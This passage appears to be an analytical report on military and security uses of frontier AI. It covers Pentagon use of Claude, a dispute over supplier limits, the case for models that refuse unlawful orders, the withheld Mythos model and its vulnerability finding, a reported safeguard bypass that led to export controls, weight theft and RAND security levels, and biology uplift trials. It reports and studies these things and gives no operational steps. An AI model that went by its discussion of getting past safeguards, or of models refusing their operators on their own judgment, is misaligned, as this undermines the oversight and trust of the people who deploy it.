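Amodei's February statement is the clearest first-hand account of what the Pentagon does with Claude. He listed intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation, operational planning and cyber operations, and described the use as extensive. He is well placed to know what his company sold, but he can't see the Pentagon's prompts, and he was trying to persuade it to remain a customer.

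Court records confirm that Claude's use in one overseas operation came up during the dispute. Michael said in a sworn declaration that an Anthropic executive had questioned that use in a conversation with a software vendor. He didn't name the executive or say whether the concern was moral, legal or technical, and he identified no attempt to stop anything. Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection. The conversation seems a weak reason to doubt that a supplier would cooperate, although a commander who heard about it second-hand during an operation might well have been alarmed.

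The Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that American forces used Claude in the January 2026 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. It later reported that they also used Claude during the strikes on Iran that began on 28 February, the day after Trump's order. These reports are decent evidence that the forces used Claude in some way, but much weaker evidence about what it contributed, such as whether it summarised documents or proposed targets.

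Nobody has published a comparison of operations with and without the model, so its uplift is unknown. But the Pentagon gave itself six months to remove a product that it called an unacceptable threat, which suggests that Claude was useful enough to be hard to replace.

### The case for leaving the limits to government

Thayer (2026), who had filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, speaks for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he objects when a supplier sells the military something essential and then reserves control over lawful uses of it, because commanders can't be sure the tool will work when they need it.

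There is also a democratic argument, because voters can remove a president but not the chief executive of Anthropic. If the law permits an operation and the elected government orders it, a company's private view of ethics seems a poor reason for it to fail. Michael also says that Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. If that is accurate, it was a bad proposal, because nobody should have to call a supplier during a missile attack.

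The argument is weaker where the law sets few limits. Congress has mostly not restricted combining bought data with AI, so a contract allowing "any lawful use" would leave the executive, rather than elected representatives, to decide how far its own powers extend. Congress could settle the matter by writing Anthropic's two limits into law or by debating and rejecting them, and either would be better than a contract.

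The argument also supports changing suppliers more than punishing one. Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another company, and Lin accepted that the department was free to choose its vendor. Declaring Anthropic a security risk went well beyond that. Other suppliers will have noticed the full set of measures, which Anthropic feared would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue.

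Whether a supplier's control over a model is a security risk depends on the kind of control. A clause in a contract can't make a deployed copy of Claude stop working. If the Pentagon broke the clause, Anthropic might never find out, and if it did, it could only complain, sue or decline to supply the next model. Those responses could cause the Pentagon serious problems over several years, but not in the middle of a battle.

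Refusals trained into a model could matter in the middle of a battle. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before they approve it, which should reveal the common refusals but not all the rare ones. If testers try 1,000 realistic requests and see no unwanted refusals, the true rate could still be as high as about three in a thousand. At that rate, an agency making 100,000 requests a month would meet about 300 refusals. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

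That is true of every large language model, as the government conceded. It supports testing them all and keeping a second supplier ready, but gives little reason to single out Anthropic. The best argument for singling it out is that Anthropic trains Claude on written principles that include respect for privacy and political freedom, so Claude might refuse an order that the Pentagon considers lawful. However, Anthropic's rivals also train their models to refuse some requests, and nobody has published a comparison of how the military versions behave.

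### The case for a model that can refuse

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar made the opposite case in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 paper from Forethought, a research organisation. People who try to seize power have always needed help from soldiers and officials, and can fail if enough of them refuse. AI that could do their work would remove that obstacle. The paper describes three dangers: AI systems built to be loyal to a country's or company's leaders, loyalties that nobody detects, and a small group having sole access to the most capable systems. It proposes, among other remedies, that AI systems should follow the law and refuse to help with a coup, even when leaders request it.

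The paper's account of how power works is persuasive. But Anthropic's two limits would have provided little of the protection it describes, because they were promises by the Pentagon, and Anthropic couldn't tell whether it kept them. Only refusals trained into Claude Gov could stop an official willing to break both the contract and the law, and the public doesn't know what Claude Gov would refuse.

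A model also has to recognise an unlawful order. Some would be obvious, such as a request to plan the arrest of a country's judges. Unlawful surveillance is harder to recognise, because a model that receives a million location records may have no way of knowing whose they are or whether a court approved their collection. An official could also divide the work so that no single request revealed its purpose. The same difficulty arose with Boko Haram's questions about motorcycles and with the phone calls that Israel's army translated.

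If one model refuses a government's request, the government can try another. Hegseth said he had many other vendors, and a capable agency could also retrain an open-weight model to refuse nothing. Replacing a supplier is far easier than replacing an army, so refusals work well as a check only if most of the capable models refuse the same requests. A refusal by one model could still delay someone attempting a coup, who needs speed and secrecy. Even the Pentagon, acting openly, allowed months to switch suppliers.

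Refusals can also be wrong. A soldier who misunderstands a lawful order rarely stops an operation, because soldiers differ from one another. But every copy of a model has the same training, so a mistaken refusal could occur in every unit that asks a similar question. The same uniformity would make a correct refusal very effective against a coup.

If the developer alone decides what the model refuses, the company gains some of the power that the government loses, and Davidson and colleagues count the heads of AI companies among the people who might misuse it. A law requiring every military model to refuse a short list of plainly illegal orders would be better. It would satisfy much of Thayer's objection, because elected representatives would write the list and suppliers would have less discretion. Someone outside the Pentagon would also have to test the models, because otherwise an official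 who planned to misuse one could have the refusals trained out of it without anyone noticing.

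## A model withheld from the public: Claude Mythos, selected access and the risk of theft

While Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon over its limits on Claude Gov, it announced a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April 2026. It considered the model too good at hacking for general release. It offered the model only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could fix their software before attackers had anything comparable.

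### What Mythos Preview could do

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes Mythos Preview as a general-purpose model whose skill at hacking came from its ability in programming and reasoning. Within a few weeks it had found thousands of flaws that the software's developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for strong security. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it.

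A defender can start repairing a flaw as soon as someone finds it, but an attacker also needs an exploit, code that takes advantage of the flaw. Mythos Preview improved most at writing exploits. On CyberGym, a test of finding flaws, it scored 83.1 percent against 66.6 for Claude Opus 4.6, according to DataNorth's *Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview with focus on cybersecurity*. It also turned 72.4 percent of the flaws it identified into working exploits, where earlier Claude models had consistently failed.

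Most of these figures come from Anthropic, which stood to gain from publicity about a model too dangerous to sell, but outsiders had similar results. The May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attacks from start to finish. The capability was therefore real, but it is much harder to support the description "the most powerful cyber weapon in history", which appears in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*.

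In May Anthropic said it was still withholding the model because no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse that might cause severe harm.

### How Anthropic chose the users

Glasswing began with 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations. They build or maintain software that many others depend on, so one repair can protect many people. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use. In June it extended the programme beyond the first 50 or so partners (Davison, 2026, *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*).

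The partners used the model through Anthropic's interface or a large cloud service. They faced fewer restrictions than ordinary customers but did not hold the weights, so Anthropic could still withdraw the model, which it can't do with Claude Gov.

Government bodies acted mainly as testers. The UK institute tested Mythos Preview, and its American counterpart, CAISI, later tested the safeguards on a public version. Anthropic also discussed the model's offensive and defensive uses with US officials. In its accounts of Glasswing, Anthropic doesn't mention any intelligence service using Mythos in its own operations.

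### What the selected users fixed

By 22 May the partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 in an earlier version. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, about 400 of them serious.

Repairs to open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse, went much more slowly. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 such projects itself and keeps a public ledger of the results, which the security company VulnCheck has checked several times. The September figures below come from *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026). Most of the November figures come from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), and the count of flaws reported but not fixed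 comes from *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026).

| | 8 September 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Listed individually in the ledger | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Marked fixed | 202 | 217 |
| Reported to developers but not marked fixed | 2,096 | 4,866 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |
| Duplicates | 2 | More than 1,650 |

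The November figures show that developers had fixed about 4 percent of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them, excluding those since withdrawn or marked as duplicates. The real share is probably higher, because developers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. In September, Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 fixes, while the ledger showed 202. By the end of November, Anthropic was reporting 629 confirmed fixes among 5,087 flaws, or about one in eight, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026).

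The main constraint was people's time. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the company's reviewers had checked only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws by October. Some of the volunteers who maintain open-source projects had already asked the company to slow down.

Maintainers also considered many of the reports less serious than Claude did. Among flaws rated by both, Claude classed 91.5 percent as high or critical, while the maintainers classed 51.3 percent that way. When VulnCheck looked in November, the project behind curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had published 34 reports from Anthropic's new scanning service. Its maintainers had decided that 19 did not describe security flaws, confirmed six as low-severity flaws, and had yet to assess the other nine.

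VulnCheck also points out that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, and takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. This is weak evidence because Glasswing was meant to tell defenders about flaws before attackers found them, so the number would also be low if Glasswing worked. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, adds that the ledger omits flaws that companies like Microsoft and Cisco fix quietly in their own products.

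Large companies probably gained the most, since they employ people to repair their own code. Customers of another Anthropic service patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks using Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that was already public. For organisations with enough engineers, access to the best model may matter less than being able to fix the flaws a model finds.

The slow repairs mattered more because defenders did not have years to catch up. By November, the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro roughly matched Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. At the start of that month, the ledger still listed thousands of reported flaws as unfixed.

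### Access for verified users

OpenAI set up a broader scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in which security professionals who verify their identity get fewer refusals in their work. By May, Anthropic had begun a similar scheme, the Cyber Verification Program, which lifted certain safeguards for approved professionals, though not yet for Mythos. In October it expanded the programme to three tiers, each with access to its most capable models, including Mythos 5.1. Glasswing's members moved into one of these tiers.

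A list of 50 organisations is easy to supervise but leaves out most people who defend computers, such as staff at small hospitals. Admitting verified users reaches many more of them, but an identity check can't show what somebody will do with the model. The hackers in the 2025 Claude Code campaign lied about their purpose, and people like them will presumably apply for access. Attackers can also steal a verified user's account, as they have stolen other customers' API keys. The provider can at least reverse a mistaken approval, unlike a release of weights.

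### The order of 2 June

President Trump's order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), set out a voluntary way for the US government to see such models early. It applies to "covered frontier models", those whose hacking ability passes a certain threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, uses classified tests to decide which models qualify.

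The order gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer could ask whether its model was covered and give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners got it. The government would help choose those partners. The order also set up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes, work that overwhelmed many open-source projects.

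The 30 days end when the developer releases the model to its trusted partners, which may be long before it reaches the public. If the framework had applied to Mythos Preview, the government could have had it before Apple or Microsoft. The order allows for rules on confidentiality, insider risk and use but doesn't spell them out, so it is unclear whether the NSA could use a model for its own hacking as well as testing.

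SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that Trump called off an earlier signing in May, reportedly after technology executives objected, and that the final version was narrower. The draft had allowed 90 days of early access, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The signed order also rules out using this framework to create a mandatory licence for releasing AI models. Ten days later, the government used a different power to stop an AI model.

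### How the government took Claude Fable 5 offline

On 9 June, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released a new model in two versions. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Claude Fable 5 was available to anyone. Its strict filters blocked many probably harmless requests about hacking so that fewer dangerous ones would get through.

On 12 June the US government placed export controls on both versions, in a directive that *Fable's Return and Fallout* attributes to the Department of Commerce. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had to deny access to foreign nationals, including those inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged on, so it suspended both versions for everyone.

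The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software flaws and written code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Many weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

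If those tests are right, the bypass added almost no risk, and the government had withdrawn a model over something that people could do with many other models. Anthropic had a strong commercial reason to reach that conclusion, but it also reports that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also interrupts ordinary programming more often. The government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again from 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day, after 19 days offline. The partners repairing critical software also had no access to Mythos 5 for the first two weeks of that period.

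Part of the trouble was that companies and governments had no agreed way to judge how serious a bypass is. Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, have since begun drafting criteria. These would cover how much a bypass adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker must still do and how easily others could discover it. Anthropic says Amazon's finding would score low on the first criterion.

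The episode also shows how completely a government can withdraw a hosted model, though the directive could have done nothing about a stolen copy.

In November Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company would pause the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

### Why stolen weights would be hard to contain

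Restricting who may use a model does little good if somebody can copy its weights. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, and much of the difference between them comes from classifiers, which are separate AI systems that run alongside it. Someone who stole Fable 5's weights would therefore get most of what Anthropic reserves for trusted partners. A capable thief could probably also remove any refusals trained into the weights.

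*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, explains that someone who stole a model's weights would need only enough computing power and knowledge of the model's basic structure to run it, and the weights might reveal that structure. Running a leading model then cost an estimated half a cent per thousand tokens, while training one had cost from $78 million to nearly $200 million. The developer could not monitor or stop the thief's use of the model, just as it could not with a downloaded model.

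Theft could be worse for defenders than an open release. When a company publishes a model's weights, defenders can hurry to update their software because they know attackers have the model. A state that stole a model would probably keep the theft secret. It would also get the model's abilities at once, instead of waiting several months for an open-weight equivalent.

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and staff at AI companies, and proposed five security levels. Each includes the measures of the levels below it.

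| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and hackers who attack at random | Standard security products and sensible login rules |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on guarded servers; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, well-funded terrorist groups and company insiders | Few people with access, through software that makes copying difficult |
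| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | Isolated storage and hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A network with no outside connection; supervised access for everyone |

RAND is less confident about SL5, the top level. It describes SL1 to SL4 as likely to stop the attackers in question, but says only that SL5 could plausibly be claimed to do so. In 2024 it considered SL5 impossible to achieve and thought companies would probably need help from national security agencies. Some of its experts thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

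The higher levels also make a model harder to use. Some of the experts wanted no more than a few dozen people to have access to the weights, while others called that unnecessary or impractical. By August 2026 Anthropic had two unreleased successors to Mythos 5, and its staff were using the stronger one heavily, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). A company that withholds such a model from the public would lose much of the model's value if it also denied its own engineers access.

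### Where the companies stand

Outsiders have little basis for judging where the leading companies fall on RAND's scale. A speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, could give only a personal estimate because the companies' levels were not public.

Anthropic's recent actions suggest that it isn't satisfied with its own security. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that the company announced on 30 November that it would delay its next frontier model by at least six weeks. Amodei said he could extend the delay if safety and security had not improved enough by January. The company also said it had fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Whether that number reflects a thorough search or poor security to begin with is hard to judge without knowing how serious the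 issues were.

On 9 October 2026 the authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested* (2026). The engineer has pleaded not guilty.

If the accusation is true, this was an insider threat, which RAND first addresses at SL3. A microphone in a meeting room can't capture terabytes of weights, but it might pick up techniques that make a model better. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) warns that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of these techniques. A state that already has computing power and skilled researchers might use them to improve its own models without stealing one.

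In the other case, researchers at Cathedral, a security startup, said their AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but said the researchers had not reached any weights, source code or conversations with Claude, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026). Anthropic accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of Anthropic's flaw-reporting programme, while Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

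No loss of weights was reported in either incident, which is mildly reassuring because it fits RAND's advice to keep weights apart from a company's other systems. But neither incident tested that separation against a determined state. Researchers at Cathedral, a startup, got into the business systems in less than a day. An intelligence service could spend years on the same company and use its internal messages to work out who has access to the weights.

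## Experiments on how much a model that does not refuse helps

Someone who stole Mythos 5's weights, or who removed the refusals from a downloaded model, would have a model that answered nearly everything. How much this would help them depends on what they could have done without it. Researchers study this with experiments called uplift trials. The three trials below all concern biology, which AI developers worry about partly because an engineered disease could spread far beyond its first victims.

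### How an uplift trial works

Researchers recruit people of similar ability and randomly divide them into two groups. Both groups attempt the same task with internet access, but only one also has the model. Graders score the results, ideally without knowing who had the model. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use a model may be more motivated or better with computers than those who don't. In large groups, it spreads such differences fairly evenly, so a gap in scores probably comes from the model.

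The uplift ratio is the model group's result divided by the other group's. A ratio of 1 means the model made no difference, and a ratio of 2 means people did twice as well with it.

If participants do badly with a model that can refuse, the cause may be either its refusals or gaps in the model's knowledge. Developers therefore often use a helpful-only model, which does not refuse and gives participants roughly the help available to someone who stole a model or used one with its safeguards removed. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) explains that this shows the upper limit of the technology's capabilities more accurately.

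Tests of helpful-only models only approximate the help a thief could get from stolen weights. On one virology test in 2025, the finished versions of Anthropic's models did better than the helpful-only versions. Anthropic acknowledges that the helpful-only version of Claude Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, still occasionally refused or underperformed on harmful biology tasks. A thief might therefore get a little more help than the tests suggest, and might get more still by training the model further, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

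A larger gap in the evidence is that none of the three studies compared people using a safeguarded model with people using the same model without safeguards. The studies measured how much a model helps people who already have internet access, not how much more it helps when its safeguards are removed.

### Anthropic's trial of weapons planning

In May 2025 Anthropic described a trial in its system card for Claude Opus 4, the safety report published with the model. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while the others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of steps.

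The internet group scored 25 percent on average, the group with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42 percent, and the group with the more capable Opus 4 scored 63 percent. Anthropic calculated uplift ratios of 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. An older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had a ratio of 1.53 on the same grading scheme.

Anthropic had decided beforehand that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's ratio was below 2.8, but Anthropic thought it was too close to rule out the danger. Deloitte's biosecurity specialists had also noted substantially more risk in some parts of the process. Anthropic therefore released Opus 4 with stronger safeguards as a precaution, including classifiers that block a narrow range of dangerous information in real time.

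The caution was justified, because the ratio is very uncertain. Anthropic attaches "± 13%" to both group averages, 25 and 63 percent, without defining it. If this is the standard deviation among the nine people in each group, the true ratio could plausibly be from about 1.7 to 3.6, and the other usual meanings would give a wider range. The upper threshold was also impossible to reach, because the internet group averaged 25 percent and even perfect plans would have produced a ratio of only 4.

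A score of 63 percent doesn't mean a plan had a 63 percent chance of working. Every participant made critical errors, though those with Claude 4 models made substantially fewer. Anthropic calls the trial controlled but doesn't describe the assignment as random. The groups were also so small that a couple of unusually able people could have shifted the averages.

The direction of change is more convincing than any single ratio. A 2023 experiment with a similar design found no statistically significant difference between plans written with a model and plans written with the internet alone, and Anthropic's three models improved in the expected order.

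### A laboratory study with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether models help novices do the laboratory work that a plan calls for. In the summer of 2025 they gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, access to a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. The participants worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in.

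An independent statistician assigned 77 people to use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI alongside the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without their safety classifiers, so participants had looser access than the public. Removing classifiers does not remove refusals trained into the weights, so the models were not necessarily helpful-only. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used a model.

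The main measure was whether a person completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did, and so did five of the 76 without. The uplift ratio is therefore:

(4 ÷ 77) ÷ (5 ÷ 76) = 5.2% ÷ 6.6% = 0.79

On its face, having a model made people about a fifth less likely to succeed. But nine successes are very few, and a standard approximation shows how little they can establish. It uses the natural logarithm of the ratio, which is −0.24, and calculates a standard error from the four counts:

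√(1/4 − 1/77 + 1/5 − 1/76) = 0.65

The 95 percent range for the logarithm is −0.24 plus or minus 1.96 × 0.65, or about −1.51 to 1.04. Converting back from logarithms gives a ratio between 0.22 and 2.83. Hong and colleagues used a different method and got 0.24 to 2.62.

The result is therefore compatible with models either more than doubling a novice's chances of success or dividing them by four. Almost all the uncertainty comes from the terms 1/4 and 1/5, which are large because so few people succeeded. If two more people with models had finished, the ratio would have been 1.18.

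The researchers planned the trial around completion rates of 40 percent with models and 19 percent without, and the experts and forecasters they surveyed predicted 27 and 12 percent. The actual rates were much lower, so the trial had only about a one in three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. This makes it weak evidence that models don't help. But about 95 percent of the participants who had models failed to finish, which is much better evidence that the models of mid-2025 could not enable most novices to complete this kind of work.

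The smaller measures suggest some benefit. People with models did better on four of the five tasks. In the cell-growing task, 69 percent of them succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the internet group, and they succeeded about six days sooner. They also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 procedural steps the researchers tracked. After seeing the data, the researchers devised an analysis that combined all the tasks. It estimated that a model made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The most reasonable interpretation seems to be that models helped modestly, mostly with getting started.

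### Biology problems on a computer

Models helped novices much more on tasks that required no lab work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave people eight sets of problems whose answers could be used for either medicine or weapons. (This is a different Zhang from the one who proposed the taxonomy of threat actors.) Ten participants with backgrounds such as English or philosophy alternated between working with and without models. Another 47, who had science backgrounds and could program, mostly did one task each. The longest tasks allowed 13 hours.

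These participants used ordinary models with safeguards, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through, Claude Opus 4. Accuracy was about 5 percent without models and just over 17 percent with them, or about 3.4 times as high. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, which compares the chance of success divided by the chance of failure in each group. The range for the odds ratio, 2.63 to 6.87, is well above 1, which would mean no effect, so the evidence that models helped is far stronger than in the laboratory study.

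| | Anthropic's trial | Hong and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 8 to 10 in each group | 153 novices | 57 novices |
| Task | Written plan, up to two days | Laboratory work over eight weeks | Problems on a computer, up to 13 hours |
| Safeguards on the model | Removed | Classifiers off | On |
| Result without a model | 25% average score | 6.6% finished | About 5% accuracy |
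| Result with a model | 63% with Opus 4 | 5.2% finished | Just over 17% accuracy |
| Uplift ratio | 2.5 | 0.79 | About 3.4 |

The largest ratio came from the study whose participants had safeguarded models. The studies differ too much for a strict comparison, but the kind of task seems to have mattered more than whether the safeguards were on.

Novices with models also outscored experts who had only the internet on three of the four problem sets that had expert scores. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could not consult colleagues, which weakens the comparison. The models often did better alone than the novices did with them. On one set of laboratory questions, the best model alone scored 61 percent, while novices with models scored 42 percent. The novices therefore did not use some of the help available, perhaps because they overruled correct answers or asked the wrong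 questions.

In one task, a long design problem, models made no clear difference. Participants scored 58 percent without them and 53 percent with them. Both groups started with the key scientific paper, so there was less for a model to find. The researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to answer.

Almost 90 percent of the people with models gave no indication of difficulty with the safeguards. Zhang and colleagues go a little far in concluding that safeguards hardly hinder misuse in realistic situations. Many of the problems resembled academic biology, which a developer may have meant to allow, and a person who doesn't mention a refusal may still have met one. Safeguards have also changed since. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the company released Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. Repeating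 the study with that original version would probably have produced very different results.

### Why results on paper and at the bench diverge

Part of the difference comes from the scoring. A written plan gets credit for each good section, even if a mistake elsewhere in the plan would make the whole project fail in the laboratory.

Some skills are also hard to put into words, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Participants in both of Hong and colleagues' groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. But this barrier may be lower than many experts assume. More than half the internet group grew cells, well above expectations. In a 2024 Anthropic pilot, all eight participants did surprisingly well at basic laboratory work, with or without Claude. The pilot found no uplift, but with so few participants and such easy tasks, it was unlikely to detect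 any.

Failing to recognise wrong answers was probably a bigger problem. For one task, the models often suggested incorrect genetic sequences and materials. Participants with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but they were no more likely to request the right ones. An expert would have noticed many of these mistakes. The novices seem to have noticed them only slowly, since their belief that the models were helping fell between the second week and the eighth. Over the same period, the internet group became more convinced that a model would have helped them.

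Using a model more did not produce better results either, at least in the cell-growing task. Four in ten participants with models never uploaded a photograph, so some of them missed an obvious way to get advice on what they were seeing.

Trials can also miss real improvements when a task has many steps. Suppose a project has ten independent steps and a model raises the chance of completing each one from 70 to 80 percent. The chance of finishing the project then rises from about 3 percent to 11 percent, but almost nine in ten people using the model still fail, and a trial with 75 people in each group could easily miss the difference. A nearly fourfold increase would be serious for a government worried about many attackers, even though a lone attacker's chance would still be poor.

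### What newer models may change

The models in all three studies are now more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, because specialised biology tools make fewer of the mistakes that held their participants back and people are getting better at using models.

Anthropic now assumes, as a precaution, that its best models can significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. Its recent tests focus on a higher threshold, which a model crosses if it lets a well-resourced team develop a new weapon without recruiting one of the world's few leading specialists.

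Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 did not cross the threshold. Specialists who mostly used a helpful-only version rated its help on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond a simple web search) to 4 (insights few experts could offer). Nobody gave it a 4, and the biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemists considered it comparable to a knowledgeable colleague, while a third gave it 0.

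In another exercise, five teams that paired biologists with experts in using language models spent 16 hours designing a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two teams included specialists in plant disease, and three had only general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. The graders could not reliably tell which teams had written which plans. If this result carries over to weapons, a state or a large group might need fewer rare experts.

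A repeat of the exercise with Mythos 5.2, released in November, used different problems. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the system card's estimate that people would have needed 15 working days to produce the same work without the model, up from 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. Since the participants had 16 hours, this would mean the model made them about seven times as fast. However, no submission scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still overestimated how original its ideas were.

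Every team in these exercises had a model, so they are not uplift trials. Seven of the nine participants in the crop exercise said the task would have been impossible without the model, but they had not tried to do it without one. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the Mythos 5.1 results, agrees with Anthropic's conclusion but criticises the evidence, because only three experts rated the model's help with chemical weapons and Anthropic disclosed no independent check. Mowshowitz also wants to know what result would have counted as crossing the threshold.

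The specialists found that Mythos 5.1 tended to begin with overly optimistic plans but readily corrected them when challenged. Users who knew what to challenge caught its errors, while others carried them forward. The trials with novices therefore understate how much a model like this helps an expert.

### What the tests can say about state programmes

In May 2025 Anthropic considered its models far from being able to give substantial help to "moderately-resourced state programs". Its evidence included automated tests and two days of conversations between one outside expert and several helpful-only versions of the models. In February 2026 it could no longer rule out such help from Claude Opus 4.6, and it added that ruling out the next level of capability "may soon be difficult or impossible" with current methods, as Zhang reports in the taxonomy paper.

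In June Anthropic went further and wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". The company still judged the model to be below the threshold for new weapons, but called this much less clear than for earlier models. The two statements are compatible, because a model can save a weapons programme a lot of work without replacing its best scientist. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists a change to that threshold, so comparing models against it is a poor way to track progress over time.

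Anthropic's public position on ordinary expert users has moved in the same direction. In a September report quoted by WDBO, it describes its 2025 models as "well below" the point at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. It no longer considers the evidence certain for today's models.

All of these are judgements by the developer, based on ratings and exercises. A real trial would need a control group that resembled a state programme, with experienced scientists, its own laboratories and years to work. No company could recruit such a group, and a government that has one would not publish the result. Several states probably have active biological or chemical weapons programmes, according to the American intelligence assessment that Anthropic cites in discussing Fable 5's safeguards.

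The trials with novices can't show how much a model would help a state. Hong and colleagues' participants worked alone and had 156 hours of laboratory time, whereas a state's scientists can divide the work, correct each other and try again the next year. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which a state already has but an amateur would have to find. A state programme might eventually finish almost everything with or without a model, so comparing success rates would show little. It would be more useful to measure how many months a model saved and how many fewer specialists the programme needed.

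More testing may not resolve the question. David Krueger, a professor of machine learning whom Zhang quotes, told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". This limitation is especially relevant to states, which have the time and skill to find uses that a tester missed in a few days.

### Military and intelligence planning

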